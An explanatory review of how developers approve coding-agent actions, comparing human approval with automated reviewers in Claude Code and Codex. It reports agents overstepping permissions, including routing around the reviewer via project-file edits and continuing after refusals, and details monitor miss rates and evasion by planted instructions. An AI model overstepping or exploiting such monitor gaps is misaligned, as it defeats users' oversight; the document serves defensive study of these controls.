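Developers approve almost every request that Claude Code shows them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says this began within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, make the same point. Both companies were introducing automated reviewers to replace most requests, so they had a reason to stress the weakness of human approval.

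### Why a high approval rate proves little

Careful review would also produce a high approval rate, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic concedes that most probably concern safe, routine commands. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a developer who reads every request and never makes a mistake approves 99%, and one who approves everything without looking approves 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes them. Claude Code's users approve 97%, which is lower than both. They evidently read some requests, but the figure doesn't show whether they refuse the dangerous ones.

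Before a larger task, Claude Code can write out the steps it intends to take and ask the user to approve them. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions, so they don't simply defer to Claude or click yes to dismiss a dialog.

One likely reason is that developers can judge a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and diffs (the lines an edit would change) give the user the most information. Most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Users also tend to have opinions about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude.

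But part of the gap may exist because a plan combines many decisions. If a plan combined 16 separate decisions and a user objected to each 3% of the time, the user would object to something in 39% of plans. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. The gap shows that developers are willing to say no, but not how many dangerous commands they overlook. Measuring that requires showing people a dangerous command and counting the approvals, as Anthropic did with 1,053 participants.

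### Allow rules and switched-off requests

Many developers have set up their tools to show fewer approval requests, or none. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that lets Claude Code run a code formatter. Others cover an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs any code it receives. A rule that allows every Python command therefore allows almost anything, including an attacker's script. Anthropic reports that 43% of users have interpreter rules and 5% have rules that allow every shell command, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all active users,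 almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a nearly unlimited one, and if they are percentages of rule writers, about half did. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user returns to Manual mode.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with requests switched off. Human confirmation can't prevent harm while requests are off, however attentive the user is.

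These choices also affect the approval rate, which counts only the requests that still appear. If impatient users switch requests off and allow rules remove requests for many routine commands, users should approve a smaller share of those that remain. Yet the approval rate rose from 93% to 97% while allow rules were spreading. This suggests inattention, but only weakly, because newer models may propose fewer objectionable commands and Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

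*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the requests gave the user too little information. One request, for example, showed a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. These counts don't prove that letting agents act without asking makes an incident more likely, since the reports don't show how many sessions ran that way without incident.

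Users who turn off approval requests may still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do this about twice as often, according to Anthropic, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. Stepping in can stop an agent that has misunderstood a task, but it often comes too late to stop a malicious script.

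### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Usage data record what people click, but not whether they read the request first. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

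Developers who reviewed code carefully did little better with approval requests. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing code and approving actions require different skills. Developers can study finished code as a diff and come back to it, but to judge an approval request they must predict, in the middle of other work, what a command will do. The command may also leave no trace in the code. However, developers who routinely inspected diffs looked more closely at four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

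When these developers interrupted an agent, they were usually correcting its work. Asked why they interrupted, 65% mentioned a misunderstood task, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Only 20% kept or checked a log of what their agents had done.

The 61% figure is easy to overinterpret. It includes developers who approve internet searches without much thought but check everything else. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow rules. They also point out that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk.

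Developers who knew more about the dangers were no more careful. Of the 147 who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey can't show which came first, and developers who approve actions carelessly may know about more incidents because more has gone wrong for them.

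Wu and colleagues recruited developers in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and the paid survey site Prolific, and offered them $6. They received 583 submissions and discarded 380. Of those discarded, 251 came from people who finished in under 13 minutes, all recruited outside Prolific. The rest included duplicates, incomplete answers, failed attention checks and five self-identified bot or language model submissions. Because so many submissions were unusable, some bad answers probably remain, and the screening may have removed some honest ones. However, the main results went in the same direction for Prolific recruits and for the others. About 64% of the respondents lived in the United States, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that the sample represents developers in general.

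### What people weigh when they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide whether to approve an agent's requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same habits appeared in a larger group. They recruited the interviewees largely through professional contacts, and the survey respondents through contacts, LinkedIn, Reddit and other social networks. No one was paid. They excluded incomplete responses, people who failed an attention check and people who were not practitioners using agents. Eight of the 115 said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about requests.

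Of those 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. On another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. That is far more than the share who said they read requests carefully, so some respondents were probably describing how they would like to behave.

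The answers about particular kinds of access are more informative, because they show what people look for.

| What the agent asks for, or where it runs | How respondents said they react | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | more likely to allow | 98.1% |
| An isolated environment | more likely to allow | 82.2% |
| Access with clear limits | more likely to allow | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | less likely to allow | 69.2% |
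| An action that doesn't fit the task | less likely to allow | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | would never allow | 61.7% |
| Full administrator rights | would never allow | 56.1% |

These rules are sensible for an agent that makes mistakes, but they work less well against hostile code. A request to install packages or run tests fits the task and mentions no sensitive data, even if the code then does harm. Read-only access can also be harmful, as the 2025 flaw in Claude Code showed. And 57.0% were more willing to approve requests when they trusted the tool or its vendor, which would have encouraged them to accept the hijacked releases from Microsoft and Anthropic.

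The interviews suggest why people stop reading approval requests. One practitioner said having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after repeatedly seeing similar requests. A third often approved requests without much thought when a deadline was close. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants, since they may reflect fatigue or time pressure.

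Refusing requests can be frustrating too. One interviewee turned down several from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

Like the survey by Wu and colleagues, this study relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Its survey also collected too little background information to compare users of different agents, or to compare junior and senior staff.

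### Habituation, and the warnings people heed

Habituation is the gradual weakening of a person's response to something that keeps happening without consequence. If one approval request in a thousand were dangerous and each took ten seconds to read, a developer would spend almost three hours reading for every dangerous command. The developer could go months without catching anything, and each harmless request makes reading the next one seem less necessary.

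Researchers saw the same pattern on phones. Android used to show a list of permissions before it installed an app, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users recruited through advertisements in apps and watched 24 others install an app. In both groups, about 17% looked at the list. Ten of the 24 didn't know it existed. Another ten knew about it but didn't look, though three of these said they used to. One participant stopped worrying about apps that requested her location after she found that a great many did. The list appeared for about 90% of apps, so seeing it did little to help users decide which ones to avoid. Few would have understood it anyway, since only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

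People took browser warnings more seriously. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people who had agreed to share their data responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser warned of malware or of a phishing site (one that tricks visitors into giving away information), users continued to the site only 7% to 23% of the time. These warnings filled the page and were almost always correct, so a careful user would have heeded nearly all of them. The rate is therefore much easier to interpret than the 97% for Claude Code, where a careful user would approve nearly everything.

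Users were less cautious when the browser warned that it could not verify a site's identity. Such warnings can be false alarms, for instance when the owner has misconfigured the site. Firefox users continued past the warning 33.0% of the time and Chrome users 70.2%. Akhawe and Felt thought repetition might explain part of the gap, because Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which removed cases where users might have been more careful.

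Technical skill may not stop people from ignoring warnings. Linux users continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks, although they did not measure skill directly and the pattern did not hold for every warning. Anthropic originally relied on approval requests in Claude Code partly because developers can read shell commands and understand the risks, but that expertise helps only if they read the request.

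A warning is more likely to keep people's attention if it is rare and usually right. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues found that varying its appearance can also help. Approval requests in coding agents are frequent, usually concern harmless actions and look much alike. Requiring a second click to approve a request would probably achieve little. Firefox required three clicks to get past an identity warning, and 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third.

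Akhawe and Felt recommended showing users fewer warnings, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. Allow rules reduce the number of requests, but they can permit much more than Firefox's remembered exceptions, which each covered one certificate on one site. An allow rule for Python covers any program written in Python. If requests are to be rare without such broad rules, something other than the user has to decide which commands are harmless, and the user never sees the dangerous commands it lets through.

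## People compared with an automated reviewer: Anthropic's test with 1,053 participants

In Claude Code's Auto mode, a second language model decides whether most shell commands may run, and the user rarely sees an approval request. Anthropic compared this automated reviewer with people in an experiment it published in August 2026. The people stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and the reviewer stopped 89%. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the experiment covered only one narrow kind of decision, and the reviewer has done far worse in other tests.

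### What the reviewer sees, and when the person decides again

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows read-only actions and edits to most files in the project folder. According to Anthropic, nearly everything else, mostly shell commands and network access, goes to the reviewer.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through it before deciding. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It does not receive Claude's explanations, because Anthropic feared that Claude could persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic added those explanations and the output of tools, the reviewer got worse at detecting when Claude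 had overstepped. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

The reviewer treats the user's messages as the source of permission. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the ban. Anthropic warns that the ban can get lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so a user who needs a firm limit should write a rule. The reviewer also blocks Claude from overwriting a branch's history unless the user names the branch, even if the user has given general permission to overwrite history.

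When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, and Auto mode resumes once the person approves the action. Claude Code also asks the person when one of their own rules or an outside tool requires their approval, and the first time Claude's file tools read something outside the project folder. If the reviewer doesn't return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

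Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly to catch an agent that oversteps while trying to help, or that makes an honest mistake. In an example from Anthropic's own offices, which involved no attacker, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

### The experiment

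Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request ran nothing harmful. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. The automated reviewer judged the same commands.

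The testers blocked 143 commands and the reviewer blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the reviewer and 6 only by the testers. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

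On these figures, if a command ran only when both the reviewer and a person approved it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. That is six more blocked commands, and a person would have had to answer every approval request in 1,053 sessions to block them.

People were worse at catching the commands that the automated reviewer missed, which is where a second check would be most useful. They blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses instead of six. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two hard ones could account for much of the difference.

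The outcome also depends on whether the person or the reviewer makes the final decision. If a person could have overruled the reviewer and had answered as the testers did, 800 of the 937 blocked commands would have run, and only 137 of the 1,053 would have stayed blocked. Auto mode gives the person roughly this power after repeated blocks. People may check a rare request that follows three refusals more carefully than one of many requests in an afternoon, but the experiment did not test that.

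The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like the habituation that researchers found with phone permissions. Some of the drop may have another cause, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap.

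Fatigue within the session can't be the whole explanation, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests from daily use of such tools, or not understood the command, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. Showing people fewer requests per session might bring the share who don't approve the command back up to 17%, which would still be a poor result.

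### What the testers lacked

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, since the code was a stranger's and there was no customer database or personal password to lose. Some may also have assumed, correctly, that the researchers would not let the study damage anything. This could have made them less careful than usual, but knowing that someone is watching can make people more careful. I expect a developer working with a live company database would look more closely than a tester paid by a vendor, but nobody has measured by how much.

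Because the project was unfamiliar, participants also lost their main advantage over a model, which is knowing what they want. The experiment therefore shows only how well people recognise commands that would look dangerous to anybody.

Most of the attacks described so far used a command that looked ordinary, whereas in the experiment the danger was in the command's text. Both people and the automated reviewer would presumably do worse when the text looks harmless, so 89% is not an estimate of how often Auto mode would stop a hijacked package.

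Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the reviewer raised false alarms in the experiment. This omission matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Earlier figures from Anthropic's own traffic suggest that the reviewer blocks very few harmless actions, but they come from a different test and an older version of the reviewer.

The testers' skill is also uncertain. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article but as developers in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces.

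Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made Auto mode the default. There it also promoted the feature as a way to let Claude work for hours, and reported that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). An outside team with access to the commands and the raw answers could settle several of the doubts above. Even with those doubts, ordinary developers would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the automated reviewer on commands like these.

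### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code), and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm scored 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. The rate was lower in Auto mode at every level of severity.

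These sessions involved real projects and real losses, which the experiment did not. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and they don't show how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 Auto mode sessions. At the published rates, about six manual sessions and about seven Auto mode sessions would have been seriously harmful, so Auto mode would have caused serious harm slightly more often despite its lower percentage.

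Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in those months. A developer about to change a live database may have stayed with manual approval because the work was risky. In that case, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed requests well. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's result but adds little independent support for it.

### The reviewer's own mistakes

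When Anthropic released Auto mode in March 2026, it published error rates from three sets of actions. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, which Anthropic counts as false alarms. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

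The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions, but it raised a false alarm on 8.5% of ordinary ones, which would have interrupted the agent often. Adding the second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic concluded that Auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had switched approval requests off, but arguably worse for anyone who checked every action carefully.

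Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure slightly understates the miss rate on new attacks, because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer. Anthropic cautions that the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, where Claude does nothing so malicious unprompted.

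### Why one benchmark found 81% missed

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the worst published result for the reviewer in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine operations work, many of them deliberately vague. A user might ask Claude to clear out old files or cancel old jobs for a range of support tickets. The test environment held similar items that belonged to other people or other systems, and an answer key listed which items Claude was allowed to act on.

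Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected at least one forbidden item. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 (81.0%) through, partly because many of them bypassed the reviewer. When Claude could not find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, and Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review. These edits made up 36.8% of all the actions. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect and undo such edits later, which works for source code but less well for a file that controls a running system.

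The reviewer also did badly on the actions it did review. It allowed 64 of 91 forbidden actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9%), so it had trouble telling the two apart and was not simply too lenient.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered the best explanation so far in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of three agents. The reviewers approved 54% of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that was not in the user's request or anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the reviewer approved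 deleting a colleague's.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's reviewer now missed 8% of the forbidden actions, Codex's 20% to 26% and Qwen Code's 20%. False alarms also fell, in Claude Code's case from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Using a more capable reviewing model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer, which counts as a block.

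The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a hurried user's instructions would not be. The missing rules also don't fully explain the reviewer's failures. Anthropic says that anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and its examples of what Auto mode should block include cancelling a job that the agent picked because the name looked similar. A reviewer that followed this standard would have stopped many of the actions in AmPermBench.

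| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | What it had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | real cases of Claude overstepping | 17% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | artificial attacks in real sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | commands also shown to the testers | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | forbidden actions after vague requests | 81.0% |
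| The same, reviewed actions only | forbidden actions after vague requests | 70.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | forbidden actions after vague requests | 54% |

The rates in the table vary so much mainly because danger is defined differently in each test. Sending secrets to an unknown server is wrong in almost any project, so a reviewer can recognise it from the command. But deleting a file is wrong only if it belongs to somebody else or the user still needs it, and a reviewer has to guess whether either is true unless it has been told.

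On those vague requests, a person might do better than the reviewer. The user who asked for the cleanup knows whether they meant their own files or everybody's. An approval request would let them say so if it named the owner, but not if it showed only a job number. Neither AmPermBench nor Anthropic's experiment put such a question to the person who made the original request.

### Codex's reviewer, and tests with planted instructions

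OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only those that need to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

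In a sample of OpenAI's own traffic, Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users. The same reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, so here too a high approval rate does not mean careless review.

The reviewer also refused 99.3% of artificial cases in which planted text had steered the agent towards running an attacker's code or sending out data. It refused 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to matter. They report that their own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they advise against treating it as a guarantee.

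Anthropic commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products directly. The company ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

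The zero is weaker evidence for Auto mode than it seems. With every check switched off, attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. The comparison is more informative for Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of those. The zero also comes from a limited number of scenarios. Ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, and a clean result on 72 scenarios is compatible with a weakness in up to about 4% of similar ones.

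An attacker who studies a particular product can be much more successful than the attacks in a fixed set of scenarios. Rehberger successfully attacked Auto mode within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, targeting one of the same models, though the number of attempts was small.

### The new default and its critics

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March as an optional preview, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since become the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health data.

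Anthropic's documentation states that Auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the company still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands tested a different situation. Its participants answered one request after another about a project they had no stake in, whereas the advice concerns a few decisions by someone who knows the system and would have to repair it. Users can leave Auto mode on and write a rule that restores the approval request for certain actions, such as deployments. Nobody has yet measured how well people review commands under those conditions.

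Willison accepts that Auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about planted instructions than about accidental damage by an agent, and wants independent confirmation of the results on them. He gives the example of a third-party package containing instructions to fetch a second, malicious package before running the tests, and doubts that any version of Auto mode could protect against that.

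According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Willison earlier objected that a language model may judge the same action differently from one occasion to the next, whereas a firewall rule is consistent. Yang and colleagues' results support him. Claude Code's reviewer saw the same 24 forbidden actions on three occasions and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. People are inconsistent too, since their performance declines over a session, so these results support fixed technical limits rather than a return to manual approval.

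Auto mode also lets Claude install any package listed in a project's requirements. As an example of the risk, Resilient Cyber cites the poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which users downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the 46 minutes they were available. Of the packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% did not pin its version in a way that would have kept the malware out. Resilient Cyber still considers Auto mode a significant improvement for the many developers who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks, provided they add limits that don't depend on anyone's judgement. Rehberger likewise advises users to run the agent in an isolated environment and monitor what it does.

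## Two experiments that changed how people are asked

In Anthropic's test with 1,053 participants, people answered ordinary approval requests and let most dangerous commands through. Two other studies from 2026 tested whether people do better when the software asks them differently. One changed what the request shows, and the other let people set rules before the agent starts work. People refused more harmful actions when the request gave them more information, though they took longer to decide. But people who set rules in advance let more unwanted actions through.

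### What the request shows

Hossain and colleagues studied actions that look harmless until someone connects them with earlier steps. In their invoice example, an agent under an attacker's influence asks to send an auditor a file of raw invoice rows, although the user wanted to share only the totals. The request looks ordinary because it doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

The study recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval request and answered 12 requests, six of which were harmless and six of which broke a restriction the user had set. The resulting 960 decisions were about tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

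The first version gave a short description of the action, as a conventional request does. The second added the exact inputs to the tool. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but quoted the user's restriction at the top, highlighted the relevant events and stated the consequence just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the volunteer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor, but still had to judge whether this broke the restriction.

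| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

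Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The approval rate for harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the request included the consequence.

The last step, stating the consequence, may have made no difference. After adjusting for differences between participants and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They give no interval for the whole fall from 55.0% to 24.2%, but even one twice as wide would not include zero.

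Stating the consequence saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log. But compared with the short description, it doubled the time, and the volunteers found the work much more demanding.

Stating the consequence also did not help in the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests when shown the log and 7 of 30 when shown the stated consequence. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short to explain such a chain. Thirty decisions are too few to settle the matter, but an attacker who can steer an agent could presumably add steps on purpose.

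### Who works out the consequence

The volunteers saw correct statements. A real product would have to produce them, and the agent is a poor source because an attacker may be steering it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files came from which others, without ever using the agent's own account of its work.

The researchers also tested the monitor without volunteers. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. Violations that depended on earlier steps were harder to find. The monitor caught 86.2% of these, but the rate fell to 75.0% when the researchers used attacks adapted to evade it and to 63.8% when part of the record was missing.

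A monitor this good could often block the action without asking anyone. In 120 runs with planted attacks, an agent built on a small open model carried out 52 harmful actions when nothing stopped it and 6 when the monitor could block them. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. With blocking on, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor handle the clear cases and asking a person when its evidence is incomplete. The request would state what is missing.

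Nobody has yet tested how people respond to a wrong statement. Someone who reads that a file contains only totals may stop looking for raw invoice rows, so a confident but wrong statement could leave that person worse off than a request with no statement.

### Setting rules before the agent starts

A better request still interrupts the user, whereas a standing rule could let people decide in advance, when they are not busy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands.

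The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, which Yan calls overreach: phoning the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and announcing the trip publicly.

One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another 44 people had an automated reviewer that allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

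| How people decided | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review with escalation | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

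The rules also saved little time. People who wrote them spent an average of 129 seconds on rules and requests together, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved every action, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving should grow over a longer period, because people write the rules only once.

### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "go ahead" for 10, so most rules left the decision for later. Participants were then asked about most of the excess actions, and they usually approved them. Of the 148 excess actions that ran under standing rules, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

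Choosing "ask" was often sensible, because the categories were broad. Someone who chose "never" for all four categories would have blocked every case of overreach, but also six of the 11 actions the tasks required. A ban on spending, for example, would have stopped both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information, where both actions in the simulated day were overreach. A ban there would have blocked nothing the tasks required, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Those who chose "ask" couldn't know what the assistant would propose, so they put off deciding until it proposed something.

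Software practitioners seem less keen on deciding case by case. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time, while 56.1% wanted finer controls over what an agent may do or access. The two studies asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

It is harder to explain why people who had written rules approved so much more when asked. This is partly because their "never" rules had already blocked some of the actions they would have refused. But if they had been asked about every action, and had refused everything those rules blocked and approved everything that ran automatically, they would have approved 148 of 245 cases of overreach (60%), still far above the 40.3% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, or perhaps a request that got past their rules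 seemed more legitimate, but neither idea can be tested with Yan's data.

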